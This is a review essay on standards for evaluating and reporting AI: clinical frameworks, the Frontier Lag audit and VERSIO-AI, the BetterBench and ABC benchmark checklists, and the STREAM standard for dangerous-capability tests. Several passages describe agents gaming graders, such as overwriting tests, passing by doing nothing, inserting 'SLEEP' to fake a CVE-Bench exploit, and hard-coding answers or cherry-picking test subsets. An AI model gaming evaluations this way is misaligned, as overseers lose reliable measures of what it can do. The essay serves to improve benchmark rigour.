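Many guidelines already exist for clinical AI. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies, Real-World Applicability, and Ethical Principles* (López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) searched six databases and the EQUATOR Network's register up to February 2026, and identified 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting clinical AI from 3,363 records. Most of the frameworks (88%) were designed for research rather than for decisions about clinical use. Only 11.4% met the review's standard for rigour, which requires a framework to call for a test on independent outside data and to consider how the researchers designed that test. Coverage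 of ethics varied widely. About 70% of the frameworks addressed transparency, but only 24.4% addressed human oversight.

The 11.4% is less bad than it looks because most of the collection consists of reporting guidelines, which would rarely require an outside test since they don't cover how to run a study. The figure mainly reflects that medicine has many reporting guidelines and few process models.

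### The Frontier Lag audit

An academic evaluation of AI typically gives an existing commercial model legal or medical questions and reports how many it got right. Most such evaluations are neither trials nor studies of a new prediction model. By the time people read the paper, developers may have released several better models. Gringras and Salahshoor audited these papers to measure how far they lag behind. They posted the audit in May 2026 and revised it that September.

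Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 with terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Claude" in the title. The search returned 112,303 records. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts for papers that tested a named model on an applied task and gave a numerical result. That left 18,574 papers in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other areas. The full text was available for 4,766 of them. The search missed papers that don't name a model in the title, and Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that it caught about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas they checked. The missed papers seem to have used slightly older models, so leaving them out probably doesn't exaggerate the lag.

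They measured distance with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score per model. GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. A paper's gap is the score of the best model publicly available on the day of the test minus the score of the best model the paper tested. A team that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) when the best available model was Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9) would have a gap of 7.9.

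The median gap across the 12,668 scorable papers was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance in that example. It grew by about 4 points a year. The best available model improved by roughly 12.5 points a year over the period, so the models in papers also improved, but more slowly. The growth was uneven, with medians of 12.63 in 2023, 2.21 in 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. The gap was largest for papers on education and smallest for papers on scientific reasoning.

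The size of the gap depends heavily on two assumptions. Only 18.4% of the papers with usable full text stated the test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. An earlier test date makes the gap smaller, because the best model available then was weaker. The main analysis also assumes that papers that name only "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early and weak one.

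| Assumption | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 10.45 |
| Undated tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Undated tests took place a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 scorable papers that state a date | 3.52 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best model it offered at the time | 2.21 |
| No papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version | 7.49 |

The audit could check its guess about "ChatGPT" against the full text of 189 papers, and the guess made the gap too large in 119 of them and too small in none. It also makes old models look more common than they are. Of the 3,868 papers from 2026 in one count, the audit lists 185 as testing nothing newer than GPT-3.5, but only 33 of those name such an old model. The opposite assumption is too generous, because many people who write "ChatGPT" use the free version. The true median for the whole set probably lies between 2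 and 10 points. The 746 dated papers avoid the first guess, but they may not be typical, because medical papers state a date far more often than coding papers.

Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that the gap was almost certain to be above zero. Researchers can hardly test a model better than the best one available, so almost any delay or cost-saving produces a positive gap, and a significance test adds nothing. The upward trend is more informative, and it held under every assumed delay and on two other capability scales.

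The audit's comparison of models within a single family is weaker. Among papers that tested a model with a stronger sibling released within 90 days of it, the median difference was 12.63 points, but most of these papers paired GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. The audit's table dates those two releases exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart, just outside the limit, and with this correction the median falls to 8.54. On one of the other scales, the median is zero.

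The audit also failed one of its own checks on the data. The two authors independently coded a sample of papers by hand and agreed on the main model only 72.3% of the time, below the standard they had set in advance. Their plan required them to stop and fix the procedure before going on, but they disclose that they didn't stop. They later switched to a mechanical rule that picks the highest-scoring model in each paper. When they tried other ways to choose among the models listed in a paper, the median stayed between 10.45 and 14.01, so this problem matters less than the guesses about dates and "ChatGPT".

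The findings about what papers disclose are firmer, because they don't depend on the capability index or on guessed dates. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts made clear whether it was on. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools said whether the model had any. Just 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than about the models tested. Some of these general conclusions may be fair, because the estimate includes papers that tested many of the best models.

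The audit found no clear difference in how good the tested models were between papers reporting that AI fails and papers reporting that it succeeds. It also can't show that any paper's result would change with a newer model, since nobody reran the tests. Gringras and Salahshoor write that a result isn't wrong just because the tested model was behind the frontier. The best model also isn't always the right one to test. A school that can afford only a cheap model needs to know how well that model works. The audit's plan included a comparison with the best affordable model, but this wasn't possible without historical prices.

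### VERSIO-AI

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for papers that make claims about what a model can do.

| Block | Items |
|---|---|
| Identifying the model | 1. Exact version; 2. Provider and means of access; 3. Dates of the test |
| Tier and comparison | 4. The model's place in its family, and why the authors chose it; 5. Declared capability frame; 6. What the authors compared it with |
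| Configuration | 7. Reasoning mode; 8. Reasoning effort; 9. Tools and retrieval; 10. Scaffolding; 11. Prompting strategy |
| Evaluation and interpretation | 12. Sampling settings and number of runs; 13. Whether the conclusion fits the evidence |

Item 5, the least familiar, requires authors to declare whether their claim is about the best models available, models in ordinary use or one price tier. The claim must fit the model they tested. A paper on GPT-5.4 mini could pass as a study of a model in ordinary use, but would fail if it claimed to describe the best models available.

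Items 1, 5 and 7 form a core, and Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers that lack any of them (item 7 applies only to models with a reasoning mode). They estimate that reporting the core items would take about two sentences. For example, a hypothetical paper that concludes "language models fail at clinical diagnosis" could instead say, "We tested gpt-5.4-mini with reasoning switched off. Our results apply to low-cost models used in this way, and not to the best models available." This wording would stop a careful reader from drawing the wrong conclusion.

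The checklist is still a draft, and its parts are inconsistent. Under the separate specification that explains the items, journals would reject papers over items 1 and 3, the version and the date, instead of items 1, 5 and 7. There is a good case for requiring the date, because it takes only a few words to state and its absence meant that the audit relied on guesses for most papers. None of the 13 item titles mentions how the authors graded the answers, although the choice of grader can change which model ranks first.

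Gringras and Salahshoor would prefer to see VERSIO-AI absorbed into existing guidelines. They argue that the medical guidelines cover related kinds of study but not simple tests of off-the-shelf models, and that none covers all seven details that determine what was tested: the model snapshot, date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffolding, prompting and sampling settings. A committee could easily add these to an existing guideline, and authors would then find them in a list they already use. VERSIO-AI would stand alone only where no guideline applies, as in much of law and education. They also describe it as a specialised form of REFORMS.

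Their account slightly overstates the gap in medicine. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* tests two off-the-shelf models and has a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* also describes TRIPOD-LLM as a guideline for developing or evaluating language models, which is broader than prediction. But this helps the case for absorption, because some researchers who run such tests already have a suitable checklist, and a committee could add the missing details to it.

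Details added only to an extension of a reporting list might reach few authors. Among the journals that Martindale and colleagues examined, 28 required the general CONSORT list and two required its AI extension.

There is no evidence yet that VERSIO-AI makes reports more complete. Gringras and Salahshoor name six papers that meet it within a limited scope, and they plan to repeat the audit in 2028. They accept that a smaller gap by then wouldn't show that the checklist caused it. Better disclosure also wouldn't give researchers access to better models. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research funders pay for it, since a team without a budget for access may have to keep testing whatever is free.

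## Checklists for building benchmarks

A mistake in a benchmark affects the results of every team that uses it. Two groups have written checklists for benchmark developers. BetterBench covers AI benchmarks of every kind, and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers those in which a model uses tools over many steps.

### BetterBench

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) divide a benchmark's life into five stages: design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers, and read about benchmarks in AI and in fields as distant as transistor hardware. They kept only the criteria that they and the interviewees agreed on and that a benchmark's developers control. They excluded criteria, such as resistance to gaming, that depend heavily on context or that outsiders can't easily check.

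Two team members scored each benchmark independently and then agreed on a result. Each criterion earns 0, 5, 10 or 15 points. For the criterion on a script that reruns the published results, a benchmark gets 15 if the script covers all the results, 10 if it covers some, 5 if the developers mention the problem without solving it, and 0 if they ignore it. Developers can therefore earn a third of the points by acknowledging a problem without solving it. Reuel and colleagues regard an average of 10 as reasonably good.

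| Stage | Checklist items | Example | Average score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | The developers report how well humans do | 10.7 |
| Implementation | 11 | A script reruns the published results | 6.1 |
| Documentation | 12 | The developers describe the limitations | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | 3 | Users can find a contact person | 9.7 |
| Retirement | 0 | | Not scored, as most of the benchmarks were still in use |

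(The totals differ between versions. The submitted paper, the source of these averages, describes 46 criteria and 24 benchmarks, although its checklist has 40 items. The published abstract of *BetterBench* gives 40 practices and 25 benchmarks.)

Sixteen of the 24 benchmarks test foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, and the other eight test systems such as game-playing agents. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the results in the original paper, and another four had a script for only some of those results. The developers of 14 had neither run the same model more than once nor reported any uncertainty, so readers couldn't tell whether a small improvement was due to luck.

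MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that nearly every developer reported at the time, had the lowest overall score, 5.5. GPQA, the benchmark from which the GPQA-Diamond questions are drawn, scored 11.0. Developers listed results on both for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini without mentioning any difference in quality.

These scores mostly reflect how well developers explain and support a benchmark. Reuel and colleagues leave construct validity out of the assessment because judging it would take experts in each field. A developer could define "scientific reasoning", explain why a set of trivia questions tests it, publish the code and add confidence intervals, and the benchmark could score well but still test memory. None of the 40 items directly requires a check that the answer key is right. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) provides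 a similar checklist for programming tests that does include a manual review of the data.

The scores are two years old, and developers may have fixed some of the problems since then, because many are easy to fix. Developers can submit new benchmarks on the BetterBench website and request a new assessment if they disagree with a score, but in September 2026 the site's front page still described the original 24 benchmarks.

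Some benchmark authors use the BetterBench checklist. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (2026) includes a completed copy for a traffic simulation benchmark, with some items marked as not applicable because they were written for AI. There seems to be no count of how many others have completed it. Reuel and colleagues also completed the checklist for BetterBench itself. In the submitted version, they answered "yes" to the item on documenting normative assumptions but left the justification blank, and some of their other "yes" answers were promises about code they had not yet released.

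*BenchMarker* (2026) reviewed 39 papers from 2013 to 2025 that released multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control. Some of the developers who reported none had taken their questions from human exams and assumed that the questions were sound.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

An agent's work, which may be a repaired program, a changed database or a booking on a website, is harder to mark than a multiple-choice answer. The benchmark's developers have to build both the environment and a way to recognise success. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, collected 17 agentic benchmarks that leading AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025. They drew on the flaws others had reported in these benchmarks and on their own experience of building benchmarks to produce a 43-item checklist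 called ABC.

ABC is based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader records a success if and only if the agent has completed the task.

| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity fails | In KernelBench, an agent's program could read the correct result from leftover memory | In WebArena, a website's limit on requests could stop a capable agent |
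| Outcome validity fails | In SWE-bench Verified, some incorrect repairs pass because the tests are incomplete | In BIRD, a question can have two correct database queries, and the grader may reject one |

Ten of the items concern task validity and 20 concern outcome validity, though only the outcome items that fit a benchmark's grading method apply to it. The other 13 cover reporting, including confidence intervals and the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Each item is worth one point or none.

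Zhu and colleagues scored ten of the 17 benchmarks. Seven lost points on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting. Only MLE-bench included a measure of statistical significance, and only GAIA included a result for anything like a trivial agent (a search engine).

### How an agent can pass by doing nothing

τ-bench tests whether an agent can serve customers while following a company's rules. The grader compares the final database with the correct one and, for some tasks, looks for certain text in the agent's replies. In the airline part, 38% of the tasks are requests that the agent should refuse, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct database after a refusal is an unchanged one, so an agent that exits immediately passes all of these tasks.

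An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, and the agent that did nothing scored 38%. The table shows how this can happen with 100 tasks, using an invented split for the working agent. The last column assumes that a repaired grader also requires the agent to tell the customer it can't help, and that the working agent failed to do so twice.

| Agent | Passes on 62 allowed requests | Passes on 38 forbidden requests | Score | Score after the repair |
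|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 38 | 38% | 0% |
| Attempts every task | 17 | 18 | 35% | 33% |

The repair barely changes the working agent's score. The original grader's larger fault was that it gave an agent credit for leaving the database unchanged, whether the agent had applied the rules or crashed. The flaw is much smaller in the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent can pass only 6% of the tasks by doing nothing.

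Zhu and colleagues classify this flaw in two ways. In their introduction, they call it a failure of task validity, because the agent passes without knowing the airline's rules. In their scoring, they deduct points under outcome validity and give τ-bench ten out of ten for task validity. Both readings are possible, because the task is too easy if success means an unchanged database, and the grader is wrong if success means a proper refusal. The distinction helps developers look for errors, but the count of seven benchmarks under each heading depends partly on how flaws like this one are classified.

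### How large the errors were

The effects in this table date from 2025, and the developers may have repaired these benchmarks since.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the tests that grade them | A cheating agent scores 100% |
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | The grader accepts a list of everything in the database | An agent that prints all the data scores 40% |
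| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The test inputs never vary in shape or memory layout | The share of correct programs is 31 points too high |
| WebArena (use of websites) | The grader accepts some padded or empty answers | Scores are 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score is 28 points too low |

The SWE-Lancer and τ-bench figures are worst cases. They are the scores an agent could get by exploiting the flaw, so published scores were not necessarily wrong by that much. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from programs and agents that were attempting the tasks, so they are better evidence of error in ordinary use.

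Other audits have found both smaller and larger problems. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traced seven of the recorded failures it examined (4.7%) to broken tasks, such as ones that sent the agent to a defunct search engine. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave agents 12 tasks from five scientific benchmarks published at NeurIPS 2025 and told them to improve the results. On five of the tasks, an agent gamed the evaluation, for example by reporting results for only a favourable part of the test set or by writing the final answers into the code. For the main experiment, the team then hid the test set, had a separate agent do the scoring and had another check for cheating. The auditing agents flagged no runs in that experiment.

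Zhu and colleagues also used ABC to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. In one type of attack, the agent tells the site's database to pause if a guess is correct, and learns the answer from the delay. The grader checked the database's log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if nothing paused. This had raised scores by 32.5 points. In another attack, the agent had to make the website contact a forbidden server. Trial runs succeeded suspiciously often, and the team found that agents could pass by contacting the server themselves. Success rates fell by 10% after the team blocked this.

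CVE-Bench is direct evidence that using a checklist can improve an evaluation as well as its documentation. But it is a single case, and some of ABC's authors had also built CVE-Bench, so they knew it unusually well. No second team reviewed the benchmark without a checklist, so it is unclear how many of the faults careful developers would have found anyway.

### Whether a high score means a better benchmark

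No study seems to have tested directly whether a benchmark's checklist score predicts how many errors it has. In a good test, one team would score many benchmarks with a checklist, and another would measure the benchmarks' errors without seeing the scores. Zhu and colleagues found serious errors in benchmarks that had lost points, but they had often deducted the points because of those errors.

Their own results show why a total can mislead. SWE-Lancer gets eight out of ten for task validity, although an agent can score 100% on it without solving anything. GAIA, a test of general assistants, gets six, mostly because it omits details such as tool versions and request limits. BetterBench has the same problem because it weights its criteria equally, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that a developer who games the assessment by meeting only the easy criteria will still produce a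 better benchmark than one who meets none. That is probably true, but a benchmark that meets none is a low standard for comparison.

A benchmark can also get a perfect score on the list and still have problems that the list doesn't cover. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and ABC has no item on simulated users. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, found errors in 40% to 47% of conversations with the simulated customer they had inherited. Not every such error changes a score, but an agent can fail through no fault of its own when the customer asks for the wrong thing.

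Developers usually score their own benchmarks. Yang and colleagues applied ABC to MultiVerse, their test of agents that run errands across many online services, and to five other benchmarks. MultiVerse scored highest, meeting 28 of the 33 applicable items. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, meets every relevant item according to its developers. These claims may well be fair. Yang and colleagues did far more checking than most, including an audit of 100 simulated conversations that found no rule-breaking in 97. But the items leave room for judgement even when outsiders do the scoring. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified the point for verified test cases, even though the reason given in their table is that the paper mentions no verification.

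A developer can also satisfy a checklist item with a poor analysis. ABC requires an estimate of how much known flaws affect the results, and Zhu and colleagues give an example answer for BIRD, which tests the translation of questions into database queries. About 11.65% of the reference queries in a sample were wrong. If *e* is that error rate and *p* is an agent's measured score, their formula puts the true success rate at *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*, so a measured score of 60% becomes 57.7%. The formula assumes that a faulty reference always reverses the verdict, failing correct queries and passing wrong ones. In practice, a wrong query will seldom match a wrong reference, so faulty references mostly fail correct queries, and the true rate is probably higher than 60%. If faulty references affect only correct queries, it is 60 ÷ 0.8835, or about 68%. A developer who copied the example answer would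 earn the point but probably adjust the score in the wrong direction.

The closest thing to an independent comparison involves GPQA. In *InfiX-V1* (2026), the developers of a language model chose their benchmarks partly by measured quality, such as whether scores rise steadily as a model trains. GPQA-Diamond fell below their minimum, and they kept it only because other developers report it. BetterBench had rated the full GPQA well above average. This is weak evidence against checklists, since GPQA-Diamond is so small that its scores are bound to be noisy, but it does suggest that a well-documented benchmark doesn't necessarily give a clear signal.

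Some researchers prefer to calculate a benchmark's quality from models' scores. *BenchScope* (2026) criticises earlier work on benchmark quality, including BetterBench, as mostly qualitative and lacking diagnostics that anyone can compute for a particular benchmark. It found that scores on two popular benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlate at 0.96, so reporting both adds little information, a redundancy that neither checklist would reveal.

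Calculated measures of benchmark quality can also mislead. *Benchmark^2* (2026) defines a discriminability score, which divides the standard deviation of the models' scores by their mean and multiplies the result by the square root of the share of model pairs that differ by more than two points. The paper treats a result above 0.4 as good and one below 0.2 as poor. If three models score 10%, 20% and 30% on one benchmark and 60%, 70% and 80% on another, the gaps are identical, but the first benchmark gets 0.5 and the second gets 0.14 because its mean is higher. A benchmark can also get a high result when the differences between models reflect something other than ability. For example, τ-bench's airline tasks could separate agents clearly by how often they do nothing.

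Validity needs other evidence. *MEQA* (2025) scores question-and-answer benchmarks directly on validity, including whether models can succeed by unintended methods and whether results agree with other accepted measures of the same skill. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies a similar idea to scores from 56 benchmarks: tests of the same ability should agree more with one another than with tests of different abilities. Bean and colleagues found that only about half of the benchmark papers they reviewed discussed validity.

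The case for the individual checks is much stronger than the case for the totals. Running an agent that does nothing takes very little work and would have exposed the τ-bench flaw before release. Other flaws are harder to catch in a trial run. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) identified 24 tasks in the AutoLab benchmark that had a shortcut to a high score. In 19 of them, the shortcut came from hidden data left within the agent's reach or from faults in the grading process. Several agents did the work without using the shortcuts, so their results didn't reveal the problem, but a later agent might use them. The paper recommends a new audit after every change to the task files, the grader, the software that runs the agent or the scoring rule. The closest item in BetterBench requires only that someone has checked within the past year that the code is still usable.

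## The STREAM standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests

BetterBench and ABC are for people who build benchmarks. Developers who run those benchmarks on a new model publish the results in a model report and usually hope for a high score. But tests of dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could help someone carry out an attack, so a low score can justify releasing it with lighter safeguards. A developer who prompts the model badly, or tests a version that refuses half the questions, will get a misleadingly low score. Readers can't spot the problem unless the report describes the test in some detail.

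STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is a guideline for reporting dangerous-capability tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published version 1 in August 2025, in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, such as questions that ask a model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. It doesn't cover cyberattacks or other risks. It also isn't sufficient for red-teaming, in which testers probe a model freely, or for uplift studies, which measure how much access to a model changes people's performance. An appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies.

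The three lead authors each drafted a list separately, starting from a checklist that their co-author Luca Righetti had written in 2024 to analyse companies' reports. They merged the drafts and took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and the companies that build the most advanced models. Five people also applied a late draft to two model reports to see whether they would reach similar scores. This consultation was much smaller than the survey behind CONSORT 2025, and the authors decided how to use the feedback. They changed or removed criteria that experts flagged as too sensitive, and some of those experts had inside knowledge of the companies' testing. Those changes probably made the standard more practical, but they also gave the companies some influence over a list that outsiders would use to judge them.

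### What developers must report

STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | Example of what developers must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What score would be worrying |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Who wrote the answer key |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | The number of runs |
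| Baseline performance | 5 | How much time the human experts had |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

No single test has to meet all 28, because some of the criteria are alternatives. Three apply only when people grade the answers and another three only when a model does. Multiple-choice tests need neither set. Three more apply if the developer compares the model with humans, and two apply if it doesn't. The number that applies therefore depends on the test:

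| Type of test | With a human baseline | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 20 | 19 |
| Open-ended, with human or automated grading | 23 | 22 |

The criteria on threat relevance connect a test to a particular danger. Developers describe the attacker they have in mind (for instance, a small group with undergraduate science training), the kind of weapon, and the capability that would help. They must also state which scores would count as strong evidence and whether they chose those scores before the test. A developer who sets the threshold after seeing the result can always set it just above the model's score. Failing even an easy test can be good evidence that a model lacks a capability. A model that does worse than undergraduates on multiple-choice questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be able to guide anyone through that work, though a model that beats them might still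 be little help in a laboratory.

STREAM gives grading more attention than VERSIO-AI does. Developers must explain how the answer key was produced and whether anyone checked it. If they used an automated grader, they must name the model, describe its instructions, and say whether they compared its marks with those of human experts or another grader. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders favoured models from their own family. Overly strict grading is also a serious problem in dangerous-capability tests, because a model that loses marks for correct answers in unexpected units will look safer than it is.

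The elicitation criteria address the ways a developer can underestimate a model. Early versions are often weaker than the public release, so the report must identify the version tested. It must also state which safeguards were active and whether the testers tried to bypass them, because a test full of refusals doesn't measure the capabilities available to someone who gets past the safeguards. Developers should also describe the prompts, tools, scaffolding and compute limits.

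STREAM comes with a model answer for every criterion, and one of them shows how much these details can matter. It gives three results for an invented model:

| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% |
| Extra scaffolding | 52.6% |
| Extra scaffolding, higher resource limits and the best of five answers | 63.7% |

In another example answer, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous skill. If that threshold applied here, the developer could rule out the danger after either of the first two tests but not after the third. Readers could not learn this from a report that gave only "47.3%".

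Developers choose which summary statistics to report, but McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to usually be the most informative. The maximum matters because a single dangerous answer could be enough for an attacker. Reports also need a measure of uncertainty.

A score of 60% means little on its own, so developers should compare it with the performance of human experts and describe who those experts were, what they could look up and how they were motivated. Experts who rush through a test for low pay will set a low baseline and make the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. Earlier models are the obvious choice, but comparing with them can hide an alarming absolute level of capability if each model is only slightly better than the last.

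The last category covers the developer's judgement. Developers must state their conclusion about risk, the evidence that would have changed it, any notable disagreements, and how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues note that some teams have had only hours or days. Developers must also predict how much the model might improve over the next three to six months, since users often find better ways to use a model after release.

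### Scores and withheld details

Each criterion has a "minimum" and a "full credit" level, and anyone can use them to score a report. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum, and one point if it also contains all or most of the full-credit details. For the criterion on uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a 95% confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of runs. A report that gives the number of runs but no measure of uncertainty gets zero.

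McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion. That requirement is probably too strict, because to judge a test, readers need to know how the answers were scored, but not what the developer forecasts for the next six months.

NeurIPS authors answer "yes" or "no" to checklist questions, but STREAM scorers look for the information itself in the developer's model report. If the paper that introduced a benchmark gives human scores but the model report doesn't repeat them, they don't count. Developers therefore can't get credit just by claiming to have reported something. Scorers can still miss omissions, because some criteria apply only in certain circumstances, such as when a developer has changed a test's recommended method. A developer who doesn't mention the change may lose no points, because the scorer doesn't know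 there was anything to report.

Developers can withhold dangerous details and trade secrets without losing points if they state in the report that they gave the withheld information to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides an attestation. For example, a company could keep its methods for breaking its own safeguards private while an outside evaluator vouches for how thorough they were. Developers can also black out parts of an example question, as long as readers can still see how difficult it is. The *Issue Brief* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, is more cautious and reserves in-depth evaluation methods for trusted networks.

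How much an attestation can confirm depends on the access the evaluator had. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time. They add that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. An institute that had a few days with a model can confirm that it received a document, but it may not be able to confirm that the company's tests brought out the model's full capabilities.

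SecureBio's practices suggest what a more useful attestation would involve. SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, and it employs two of STREAM's authors. It discloses which versions of a model it could use and says publicly if its access was inadequate. Companies can ask it to remove confidential business information from a report but not unfavourable results, and SecureBio states whether any redactions affect its conclusions. It sometimes asks companies to pay for the work, and it discloses this too. Readers still have to trust SecureBio, but they know the conditions under which it did the testing.

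### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available, so reporting across the industry is probably worse than the results suggest. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or one with too little detail to compare.

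The three authors scored five categories for each test and the interpretation category once per report. Two of them scored most of the tests independently and wrote down their reasons, but only one did so for Gemini because time was short. All three then discussed every judgement, settled the few disagreements that remained by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

To see what was possible, Reed and colleagues took the best score that any test in any report had achieved on each of 23 criteria:

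| Best score in any of the three reports | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Fully satisfied | 8 |
| Partly satisfied | 8 |
| Not satisfied | 7 |

No report came close to this combined result. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. The highest count for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. (The totals of 20 and 23 may be the wrong way round. OpenAI had made ProtocolQA open-ended, which should bring more criteria into play than the multiple-choice test in the Claude report.)

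Reed and colleagues name three of the seven criteria that no report met: an example question, a full description of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The missing example matters most for private tests. Anthropic's report includes a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers can't tell whether they test recall of facts or the ability to plan. One question with the dangerous parts blacked out would have helped, and OpenAI had published questions in that form in 2024. The reports did contain some basic information about elicitation, but they scored zero on that criterion because they missed part of the required minimum. Companies may have had security or commercial reasons to leave things out.

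Anthropic came closest on the last point because it published thresholds for individual tests. But it didn't explain how it would combine the results, so readers couldn't tell how many tests the model would have had to pass or fail for Anthropic to reach a different conclusion.

Other gaps are harder to excuse, because the missing information was already public. The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts, so it showed only that the model was somewhat better than its predecessors. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. They disclose that one of these comparisons is unfair to the experts, who had answered a harder version of a virology test than the model did.

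All three raters helped write STREAM, so they know what each criterion means. That probably made their scoring more consistent, but other people might interpret the criteria differently. The body of the paper gives no rate of agreement between the two initial raters, although STREAM requires developers who use human graders to report one. Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores. The three reports came out before STREAM did, so their scores can't show whether companies follow the standard, but they do provide a baseline for later comparisons.

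### How the answer format hid an improvement

The harder version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory experiments, also changes what the o3 report appears to show. OpenAI used a format with one correct choice per question. SecureBio recommends a format in which the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, and it later tested both o3 and its predecessor o1 that way.

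| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| One correct choice (OpenAI's report) | 59% | 59% |
| All correct statements (SecureBio) | 35% | 44% |

Readers of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, a skill that could matter for biological weapons. In the recommended format, however, o3 scored nine points higher.

The two formats require different amounts of knowledge. If exactly one of five statements is correct, a model that guesses will be right 20% of the time. If one or more may be correct, there are 31 possible selections, and a random one will be right about 3% of the time. A model that knows only one of two correct statements can often pass in the single-answer format, but it needs to know both to pass in the multiple-answer format. Two models with different amounts of knowledge can therefore get similar scores in the single-answer format.

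Reed and colleagues suggest that the easy format could no longer distinguish between the models. That is plausible, but the format was not the only difference. OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. Its report also gave no confidence intervals for the result, so some of the difference could be chance.

OpenAI stated which format it had used, and it couldn't have disclosed a departure from SecureBio's recommendation, which was published only after the o3 report. But it could have warned readers that the easy format might hide differences between strong models. In the same report, OpenAI clearly explained its change to ProtocolQA.

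### Use since 2025

STREAM doesn't seem to have had a second version, and its authors don't seem to have extended it to other risks. Other groups have produced separate guidance, such as IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, which covers risks from models that companies use internally. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists STREAM in its references, though under the wrong title. There is no sign that any company has cited STREAM or said it follows the standard in a 2026 model report, though a company could use the template internally without mentioning it.

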